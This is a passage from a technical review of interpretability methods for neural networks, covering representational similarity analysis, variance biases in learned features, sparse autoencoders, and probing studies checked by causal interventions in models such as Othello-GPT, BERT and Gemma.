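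With enough hidden units, this freedom can make RSA scores almost meaningless. Suppose a researcher compares a ReLU network with a reference, such as a table of similarities from brain recordings. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, then in almost all cases the network can be changed, without changing the function it computes, to bring its correlation with the reference arbitrarily close to either +1 or −1. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, this covers sets of up to 785 images. For 10 images, 44 hidden units beyond the minimum the function needs are enough.

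Theiss and colleagues use this to question a popular explanation of why large networks often have similar representations, namely that harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions. If networks grow as their tasks get harder, the range of possible representations need not shrink.

As in the linear case, choosing the smallest weights can remove the freedom. The auxiliary part then disappears, and each essential feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. This holds only if the essential features alone can reproduce the whole function, and the similarity matrix is unique only if there is only one way to do so. The results cover networks with one hidden layer, and Theiss and colleagues don't claim that their symmetries include every way of computing the same function.

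### Computing on encrypted states

In the examples so far, a suitable linear probe could still read what the network used. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a more extreme possibility, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces a new encrypted state, which decrypts to the state that the ordinary calculation would have reached at that step.

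A toy version shows how this can work. Choose a secret odd number, say 101, and hide a bit *m* (0 or 1) in the number

*c* = *m* + 2*r* + 101*q*

where *r* is a small random number and *q* is any whole number. To decrypt, divide *c* by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). With *r* = 3 and *q* = 7, the bit 1 becomes 714. With *r* = 2 and *q* = 5, it becomes 510. Someone without the secret can multiply these to get 364,140. Dividing that by 101 leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the answer is 1, the correct product of the two hidden bits. Adding them gives 1,224, with a remainder of 12. That decrypts to 0, which is right for addition in which 1 + 1 wraps round to 0. Addition and multiplication of bits are enough to build any logical circuit, although this toy scheme fails once the remainders grow past 101. Practical schemes have to control that growth.

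A linear probe trained on such states would be unlikely to find the bits, even though every later step depends on them. So a system may use information that a probe fails to find. Lampinen and colleagues add that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which they take as a possible hint that practical constraints push brains and trained networks towards simpler formats.

### Which solutions training produces

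All of these results concern networks that can exist, and they don't establish how often training produces them. Braun and colleagues say explicitly that they set aside how a network would arrive at a given solution, and they deliberately looked for their elephant examples.

Other work examines which solutions training favours. Engineers usually train networks with some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples. *Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses SGD to train two-layer linear networks to copy their input, with random noise in the target outputs. The network copies perfectly if the first layer applies any invertible matrix *A* and the second applies *A*⁻¹, so the training objective does not favour any particular *A*.

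SGD still led to particular solutions. In the simplest version, each of the two layers has one weight, and the weights must multiply to 1. Training quickly found such a pair, and the weights then drifted until both were 1 or both were −1. Arditi and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which SGD's finite steps and random batches act like an extra penalty. For networks that copy perfectly, the penalty is proportional to *w*₁² + *w*₂², the same sum as in the weight-noise example, and is smallest at those two points.

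In larger networks with equal noise in every target output, the theory predicts that *A* will be a rotation or reflection, which leaves the similarities among the inputs unchanged. The trained networks came close to this. Uneven noise stretches the hidden layer. If one output has 16 times the noise variance of another, the theory predicts that the first layer will stretch the matching direction twice as much. The network still just copies its input, so the similarity matrix here partly reflects noise in the training labels. Arditi and colleagues don't prove that SGD always reaches the predicted solutions.

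Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, apply the same approximation to deeper linear networks. Almost all solutions with the lowest training error have hidden layers that don't match across networks, again because one can insert a matrix and its inverse between layers. But the solutions that also minimise the SGD penalty match perfectly, up to rotation and overall scale, even between networks of different depths trained on differently transformed versions of the same data. In an experiment with handwritten digits in *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), two linear networks came to match in this way at every pair of layers. The proof needs special conditions, including label noise independent of the input, and extending it to nonlinear networks remains an open problem.

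The results are less simple even for a very small nonlinear task. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units on "exclusive or", where the task is to detect whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ. Of these, 296 reached almost zero error, and they fell into two groups. In 140 networks, the hidden units depended on the difference between the inputs, which is zero when they match. In the other 156, they depended on the sum, which is zero when the inputs differ. The similarity matrices of the two groups were nearly uncorrelated, although all 296 networks classified all four possible input pairs correctly. Theiss and colleagues used all four examples at every training step, so training lacked the randomness behind the SGD penalty. The groups also compute different functions for inputs between those four points, so no parameter symmetry connects them.

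Training can also favour some features over others within a single network. Lampinen and colleagues studied a network that had learned to report both an easy and a hard property of its input. They found that the easy property accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5 per cent.

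## Experiments with networks trained on known features

The easy and hard properties in that last example come from experiments in which researchers chose what a network had to compute. Nobody has a full list of the features that a language model uses, so when a method finds some of them, researchers can't tell what it missed. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to output particular features of their input until the outputs were correct on new inputs. They then knew which features the hidden layers had to carry, and could check what each method found against that list.

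### An easy feature and a hard one

In the simplest experiment, an MLP with four hidden layers receives a list of zeros and ones and has two outputs:

easy = *A*

hard = (*W* + *X* + *Y* + *Z*) mod 2

Each letter stands for a different entry in the list, and the remaining entries are noise. The hard output should be 1 when an odd number of its four entries are 1. Knowing three of the four doesn't help predict the output, because the fourth can always change it. The two features are statistically independent, and the trained network got both right on every held-out input. Each feature determines one output, which the network computes from a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore treat the features as having equivalent roles once the network has computed them. They acknowledge that others might count the extra computation needed for the hard feature as part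 of its role.

To measure how strongly the last hidden layer represents a feature, they did the reverse of probing. They predicted the activations, *h*, from the feature, and calculated what share of the variance this accounts for:

*R*² = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *ĥ* is the best linear prediction of the activation from the feature alone, and *h̄* is the average activation over all inputs. A feature can account for a tiny share of the variance and still be decodable and used. For example, colour remained decodable and used after the small network's hidden layer was rescaled by diag(10, 0.1), even though shape then accounted for 99.99 per cent of the variance.

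The easy feature accounted for about ten times as much variance as the hard one, and even the units that carried the most information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one. The variance due to the easy feature also kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

A steering test showed that the network used both features, despite a tenfold difference in variance. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues steered along the difference between the activations predicted when the feature is present and those predicted when it is absent. Steering along the easy feature's direction could flip the easy output for every input without changing any of the hard outputs. Steering along the hard feature's direction could likewise flip the hard output without changing the easy outputs, except at extreme strengths. Flipping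 the hard output took a smaller push because the activations for the hard feature's two values are closer together.

### What common methods find

Many methods use variance as a proxy for importance. Principal component analysis (PCA) does so explicitly by finding the direction along which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Researchers often plot activations along only the first two directions. In such a plot, the network's activations formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature made no visible difference.

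Lampinen and colleagues also computed one network's outputs from only the top components of its last hidden layer. With two components, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one. Training on more easy features moved the hard feature to a later component, from the third with one easy feature to the sixth with four.

Regression has a similar weakness. Neuroscientists often judge a model of a brain region by how much of the region's activity it predicts. A model containing only the easy feature would predict over half the variance in this network's last hidden layer while missing one of the two features the network computes.

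A rough calculation shows why RSA scores also follow the easy feature. Suppose a hidden layer contains only the two features, each coded as +1 or −1, and the easy one has ten times the variance of the hard one. The similarity of two inputs is then proportional to

*S* = 10*E* + *H*

where *E* is 1 if the inputs have the same easy value and −1 if they don't, and *H* is the same for the hard value. If the features are independent and balanced, *E* and *H* are uncorrelated across pairs of inputs. The network's similarity table therefore has a correlation of 10/√101, or 0.995, with that of a network that computes only the easy feature. Its correlation with that of a network that computes only the hard feature is 1/√101, or 0.10.

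*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found that a network trained on both easy and hard features closely resembled one trained only on the easy ones. Networks trained on the same hard task also resembled each other less than networks trained on the same easy task did. *Representation biases*, a later perspective by Lampinen and colleagues, gives a more extreme case. It compares networks trained on several hard features with networks trained on several easy features of the same inputs. The hard-task networks resembled each other less than they resembled the easy-task networks, even though the easy-task networks couldn't do the hard tasks.

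Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may have the same problem, because they are trained to reconstruct activations accurately and high-variance features contribute most to the error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs all explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the best recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The activations didn't come from a network performing a task, so the test doesn't measure whether a network uses the features that SAEs find.

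### Where the bias comes from

Networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to end up with more variance in the network's representations. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of order, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. The hard feature had more variance at first, but the easy one soon overtook it. The final gap was smaller than in networks that learned both features together, so order explained part of the gap in those networks.

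Another part comes from the number of ways to compute a nonlinear feature such as exclusive or (XOR). When *X* and *Y* are each 0 or 1, one method computes "*X* or *Y*" and "*X* and *Y*", then subtracts the second from the first. Another computes "*X* but not *Y*" and "*Y* but not *X*", then adds them.

| *X*, *Y* | Hidden layer, first method | Hidden layer, second method | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
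| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first method gives the two middle inputs identical hidden activations, and the second does the same for the top and bottom inputs. Each discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no function can convert either hidden layer into the other. The two groups of XOR networks that Theiss and colleagues found differ in the same way. With either method, XOR explains only a third of the hidden layer's variance, although the layer only computes XOR. By contrast, all the simple ways to represent an easy linear feature are linearly equivalent.

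To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from the full pattern of the hard feature's inputs instead of from the feature's value. Four binary inputs have 16 possible patterns, and giving each pattern its own indicator lets a linear regression capture any function of those inputs, including intermediate steps like those in the table. In networks that learned both features together, a large gap remained. In networks that learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and for some hard features it reversed slightly. The order of learning and the variety of possible solutions seem to explain most of the bias in these networks.

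A feature's frequency, as well as its difficulty, affects how much variance it explains. A feature present in 10 per cent of the training inputs explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them, although the networks output both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features get more training updates and are therefore learned earlier. But some of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. If two features shift the activations by the same amount, the variance each causes is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of inputs that contain it. This product is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one.

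In transformers that read a string of letters and reported eight features of it one after another, the features reported earlier generally explained more variance just before the output. In transformers trained on English sentences, features with many possible answers, such as which noun is the subject, explained more variance than features with only two, such as whether that noun is plural.

Image classifiers with residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward alongside its output, showed the opposite bias. They represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour first. The bias shifted back towards colour and texture when other objects appeared in the picture. In MLPs, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, could also remove or reverse the bias, depending on the training algorithm. Researchers therefore can't apply a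 standard correction for these biases without knowing more about the network.

### How test images can make different networks look alike

Earlier work had found that the choice of test inputs can also make RSA misleading. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained one image classifier normally on ten categories of photograph, and others on the same photographs with one pixel altered, in a position that depended only on the category. The latter learned to rely on the pixel: they classified images perfectly when it was present and did little better than chance when it was absent.

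In one version, the researchers chose the ten positions so that the distances between them matched the differences between categories inside the normal network. On images with the altered pixel, this pixel-reading network scored almost as high against the normal one as a second normal network did. They call this a mimic effect, in which two systems that respond to different features have similar tables because the features vary together across the test images. When they removed the pixel, the two networks' score fell. This is a modulation effect, in which the score depends on the test images. Here the test images alone produced misleading scores, without the rewritten weights used in the proofs for linear networks.

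Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. A network that relied on a small added patch matched the monkeys' activity as well as a normally trained network did. In the last experiment, which used human brain data, they positioned the pixels by category instead of copying the brain's similarity table. Pixels for related categories were near each other, with animate things in one part of the image and inanimate things in another. The pixel-reading network again did as well as the normal one.

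This makes accidental matches more plausible, because related categories in ordinary photographs often share colours and textures as well as shapes. To show that such a match explains a particular published result, researchers would still need to find the feature responsible. Dujmović and colleagues still recommend RSA for testing explicit hypotheses, for example by comparing brain activity with a table calculated from the brightness of each image.

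### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, and check that the simplified version gives the same answers. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two versions still agree when the inputs change. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets to predict the type of the next closing bracket.

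An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a vector for the current position, called a query, with a vector for each available position, called a key. Friedman and colleagues kept only the few dimensions of these vectors that accounted for most of their variation over 1,000 training strings. With four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket structures seen in training. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions.

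Another simplification made the head attend only to the position with the highest score. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, this version did slightly better than the original, so someone who studied only the simplified version would instead have overestimated how well the network generalises.

The researchers found similar gaps in transformers trained to complete Java code. One head appeared to copy repeated words in the same way as the two-head circuit that Elhage and colleagues described. Simplifying this head reduced agreement with the original on those words to 75 per cent in Java and to as low as 61 per cent in programming languages the network hadn't seen. Friedman and colleagues suggest that features with little variance may be unnecessary for easy, familiar cases but important for unfamiliar ones. If so, a simplification based on variance would discard what the network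 needs to generalise. They note that some gaps might shrink if researchers included unfamiliar inputs when choosing the dimensions to keep.

### How much the bias limits interpretation

The bias limits how confident researchers can be that they have found everything important, but Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude that analysing representations is useless. The strong features do affect behaviour, and the network that computes both features resembles the easy-only network partly because the two networks share a computation. Strong representation can also influence later learning. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers trained new classifiers on a network's hidden layer to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

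Giving all directions equal weight, regardless of variance, would also obscure the hard feature, but with noise. The two-feature network's last hidden layer has 64 units and feeds only two outputs, so at most two directions in it can affect behaviour, and most of the others carry noise.

Interventions provide stronger evidence, but researchers often intervene on something they have already found with PCA, regression or clustering. If those methods are biased towards easy features, the interventions will confirm that easy features matter and leave the hard ones untested. Researchers who push one feature far enough to determine the output by itself may also conclude that it is the only cause, when a weaker feature normally contributes too.

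Lampinen and colleagues propose describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and asking which representations account for each part of it. In the two-feature network, this would work even if a researcher had found only the easy direction. Steering along that direction leaves every hard output unchanged, so the researcher would know that something else produces those outputs and keep looking. The approach is harder to apply to a language model or an animal, which has too many behaviours to list. Lampinen and colleagues recommend testing across varied situations, because different situations may engage different mechanisms.

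### From small networks to large ones

All of these trained networks were small by current standards, and most of the data were synthetic. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might have different biases, especially language models, whose representations of a feature can change with context. They cite work by Thomas Fel and colleagues on a larger image classifier trained on ordinary photographs. That classifier also learned simpler features earlier, but the simpler features tended to matter more to its decisions. Variance and importance may therefore be more closely related when the task isn't designed to make all features equally useful.

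Variance is an unreliable guide to importance in real language models too. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that 2 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2's residual stream held 90 per cent of the variance after an early layer. Keeping only the top 8 dimensions, with about 95 per cent of the variance, raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 dimensions, with 99.9 per cent of the variance, still raised it to 145. The experiment discarded hundreds of dimensions at once, so it shows that the low-variance ones matter together but doesn't identify which ones matter or what they do.

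The cause may also differ from the one in the small networks. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction holds 93 to 94 per cent of the variance at two layers of the language model Pythia-1.4B. When SAEs no longer had to reconstruct that direction, far more of their top 50 features recurred between training runs, with the share rising from 8 to 92 per cent at one of the layers. At the final layer, the direction held only 11 per cent of the variance, and removing it did not make more features recur. The distortion at the other two layers comes from one dominant direction, which needn't correspond to an easy feature.

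Some evidence also suggests that language models treat high-variance directions differently. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how much the MLPs in a language model amplify or shrink activations along about 1,000 directions at each of several layers. This gain tended to rise with variance. At one layer, the MLP shrank random directions about four times as strongly as directions associated with concepts, which had higher variance. However, each measurement covers only one MLP's response, and information can bypass that MLP through the residual stream and affect the model's output later.

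## Probing studies checked by intervention

Unless an experiment is designed around known features, researchers have to guess which quantities a network might compute, train probes to detect them, and then intervene to test whether the output depends on them. Probes and interventions often give conflicting results.

### Early checks on probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's score can come from the probe itself rather than from the activations. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Random tags follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which tag goes with which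 word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP could memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which helps it memorise labels. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still presented control tasks as a baseline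 for probe accuracy.

A selective probe shows more convincingly that a property is in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing properties from BERT's final activations:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
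4. Let BERT predict the word from the altered activations.

They also removed the same number of random directions, because any large deletion might make BERT's predictions worse. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
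| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, but removing phrase-boundary information did no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because it involved removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which leaves very little information of any kind.

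The finding about phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In this test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. They suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case the information would remain in the final activations after the model had stopped using it.

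### A board that the network does use

Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. A player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict a legal next move from lists of moves such as "A4". It received no picture of the board and no rules.

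Probes could decode from the network's activations which squares were empty and which colour occupied the others. The researchers then edited the activations until the probes decoded a different board, and the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board. Harding's misrepresentation criterion requires this kind of evidence.

The original Othello probes were nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes also worked if the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and that adding a direction to the activations was enough to change the model's moves. A weak probe score may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong labels. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven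 language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features. This strengthens the case that such models represent the board, but the evidence that they use this representation comes from editing the activations.

In Othello, the current position determines which moves are legal, so a network probably has to track the board to predict them reliably. But many tasks can be solved in several ways, and a network may solve them without using a quantity that looks essential to a person.

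### Decodable steps that the answer bypasses

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task with an obvious sequence of steps. The network receives a number *N* from 0 to 999, a base *B* from 2 to 30 and a digit position *D*, counted from 0 at the right. It must output the digit at that position when *N* is written in base *B*:

answer = ⌊*N* / *B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B*

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and "mod *B*" means the remainder after dividing by *B*. For example, 523 in base 7 is 1345, because 523 = 1·343 + 3·49 + 4·7 + 5. To get the digit at position 2, the formula divides 523 by 7² = 49, which gives about 10.67, rounds that down to 10, and takes the remainder after dividing by 7, which is 3.

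Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer transformers, starting from different random weights. On combinations of *N* and *B* absent from the training data, the networks' accuracy averaged 99.83 per cent. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict each quantity in the formula at each token position and layer. They scored the probes with *R*², the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe accounts for. The researchers also predicted each quantity from the raw values of *N*, *B* and *D* to check whether the probes merely exploited simple correlations.

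| Quantity | Value in the example | Best probe *R*² | Where | *R*² from raw inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *B*ᴰ | 49 | 1.00 | position of *D*, layer 0 | 0.25 |
| *N* / *B*ᴰ | 10.67 | 0.96 | position of *D*, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| ⌊*N* / *B*ᴰ⌋ | 10 | 0.96 | position of *D*, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| ⌊*N* / *B*ᴰ⌋ mod *B* | 3 | 0.94 | output, layer 9 | 0.33 |

The quantities become most decodable in the order the formula uses them, which suggests but does not prove that the network follows the formula.

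Probing untrained copies of the networks weakens that conclusion. These copies, which have random weights, couldn't do the task, but probes could still decode the intermediate quantities from them to a substantial degree, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Training closed 98 per cent of the gap between the untrained probe score and a perfect one for *B*ᴰ, but at most 33 per cent for the two quotients. Darade and Thorat suggest that the architecture, how the prompt is split into tokens and the structure of the data can all make a quantity decodable before training.

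They next examined what the output positions read from the position of *D*, where the quotients were most decodable. Besides its key, each position has a value, which is the vector that an attention head copies from it. For each prompt, the researchers chose a second prompt, the donor, and gave the output positions the keys and values from the donor's *D* position at every layer. They changed nothing else, including the activations at the *D* position itself. If the output positions were reading *N* / *B*ᴰ, a donor with a different *N*, *B* or *D* should change the answer.

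The table shows the results, with example donors for the prompt (*N*, *B*, *D*) = (523, 7, 2), whose answer is 3.

| Donor differs in | Example donor | Donor's answer | Original answer kept (%) | Donor's answer given (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *N* | (255, 7, 2) | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| *B* | (523, 16, 2) | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| *D* | (523, 7, 1) | 4 | 0 | 99.84 |

The output positions therefore use this connection to determine which digit the prompt asks for, and the quotients at the *D* position don't affect the answer. The quotients can't reach the answer by another route, because only the output positions come after *D* in these prompts.

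Blocking the connection at selected layers showed that the early layers matter most. Accuracy stayed at 99.75 per cent when the researchers blocked layers 4 to 9, but fell to 73 per cent when they blocked layers 0 and 1, and to 32 per cent when they blocked all ten. Patching layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer 68 per cent of the time.

*N* and *B* might still have combined with *D* elsewhere before reaching the output. To check, Darade and Thorat worked backwards from the output positions, keeping only the attention links whose removal noticeably reduced accuracy. Networks restricted to these links, about a fifth of the candidates, still averaged 93.4 per cent accuracy. In the resulting circuit, *N*, *B* and *D* reach the output positions by mostly separate routes and combine only there. The three networks agreed on 17 of 18 connections between positions, so the pattern doesn't depend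 on one particular set of starting weights.

The study doesn't establish how the output positions calculate the digit. Those positions might compute a quotient, so Darade and Thorat don't claim that the network never follows the formula. They reject only the more specific account the probes suggested, that the network calculates the quotient at the *D* position and sends it on. They also credit the probes with providing a hypothesis precise enough to test.

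### Matching brackets

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar split in two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer that learned to continue strings of nested brackets. After "([{}", for instance, the only closing bracket allowed is "]", because "[" is the most recently opened bracket that is still open.

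The researchers used probes to look for the most recent open bracket, depth (the number of brackets currently open), and distance (how far apart two brackets are in the nesting structure). The first probe identified the most recent open bracket perfectly. The probes for depth and distance were weaker, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.35 between predicted and true values.

When the networks reach a closing bracket, the head in the second layer directs almost all its attention to the matching opening bracket. In four harder versions of the task, removing that link lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale of 0 to 1, while removing a random link lowered it by 0.014. Erasing the decoded depth directions from the residual stream did not lower accuracy on the harder versions. Erasing two distance directions from a base network did not meaningfully lower accuracy either, although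 erasing two random directions lowered it by 0.197.

In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues report a result that complicates the conclusion that depth and distance are decodable but unused. They removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys that the second-layer head uses to choose where to attend. Attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. The decoded directions therefore seem to help determine where the head attends, even though erasing them from the residual stream has little effect.

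Timing may explain the difference, because the researchers trained the depth and distance probes on the last layer's output, where erasing something comes too late to affect earlier attention steps. However, they don't report a matching figure for removing random directions from the queries and keys. Removing 8 random directions from the residual stream lowered accuracy by 0.485, so general damage may account for part of the fall in attention.

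### Probes in large language models

Another difficulty with large language models is that, even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, its weights may be a poor guide to which features are responsible. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". A known truth direction in its activations separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

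To break that direction into parts, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. If feature *i* has activation *f*ᵢ and direction *d*ᵢ, the score of a probe with weights *w* is approximately

*w*·*h* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ (*w*·*d*ᵢ)

One ranking ordered features by the size of *w*·*d*ᵢ, which measures how closely each feature aligns with the probe. Another ordered them by how much a tiny change in each feature's activation would affect the difference between the "True" and "False" logits. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 in each were different.

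Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13 per cent of statements, and removing 54 flipped it for up to 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 per cent of answers, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features then flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5 per cent.

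Comparing sets of 16 features with the whole direction helps to locate the problem:

| Removed from the activations | Answers flipped (%) |
| --- | --- |
| The whole truth direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6 |
| 16 features high on both rankings | 12.1 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| 16 features with the most sensitive logits | 5.4 |
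| 16 random features | 0.8 |

The truth direction influences the model's answers. Ranking features by alignment misses many of those involved because it ignores their activation, *f*ᵢ. A feature can align closely with the probe and still contribute nothing because it is rarely active. The most effective set of features, which Tiwari and colleagues chose by combining alignment with activation, had almost as much effect as the whole direction. The results don't identify a mechanism for lying. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct, and overall accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent.

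How well decoding predicts control can also vary between models. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested whether four models represent category membership, such as Paris being part of France. They first measured how often a linear method recovered the right category from the activations. Then they subtracted the direction for "part of France", added the one for "part of Germany", and counted a success if the model gave Germany a higher probability than France.

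| Model | Correct category decoded | Successful steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.35 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B had almost equal decoding results but very different steering results. Random directions of the same size succeeded at steering Llama 3.1 8B only 0.14 per cent of the time, so the choice of direction clearly matters. Directions learned from one subject area, such as places, often still decoded categories in another, such as people, but were much worse at changing the model's predictions there.

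The difference between models depends partly on the test. When Sakata and colleagues counted how often the new category became the model's top choice on a narrower set of edits, all four models scored between 31 and 38 per cent, and Qwen3 14B was not the lowest. A low steering score also doesn't prove that Qwen3 14B makes less use of what it represents, because the method may have found an ineffective direction.

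A probe may also detect something other than what its label suggests. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. When a probe can decode the answer early in this reasoning, some studies take that as evidence that the model has already decided. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether the probe instead detects the name the model is about to write. In puzzles with several candidate answers, they took activations from just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe on these activations to predict the next candidate mentioned and another to predict the final answer.

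In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6 per cent of the time, against 23.4 per cent by chance. The second was right 22.1 per cent of the time, against 18.6 per cent by chance. The final answer became decodable later, but mainly as the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18 per cent sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, and rose to 86 per cent one token before.

The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions. Probes beat their baselines by 63 percentage points for the final answer and by only 23 for the next option mentioned. They could predict the final answer even before the model had referred to any option. Because the model, task, probe and choice of positions had all changed, Han and colleagues couldn't determine which change caused the reversal.

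The researchers also tried to test whether the decoded information controls the answer, by steering Qwen3.5-4B's activations in the direction that made the probe favour a different candidate. As a check, they steered at the point where the model writes its answer, where steering should change the answer if the method works. None of 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion from the steering about whether the information has a causal role.

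An exploratory test replaced the whole activation just before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model then named the second candidate 70 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer almost never changed. But an activation from just before a name must contain whatever the model needs to write that name, so the swap provides little evidence about how the model reaches its decision.

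### What probes and failed interventions support

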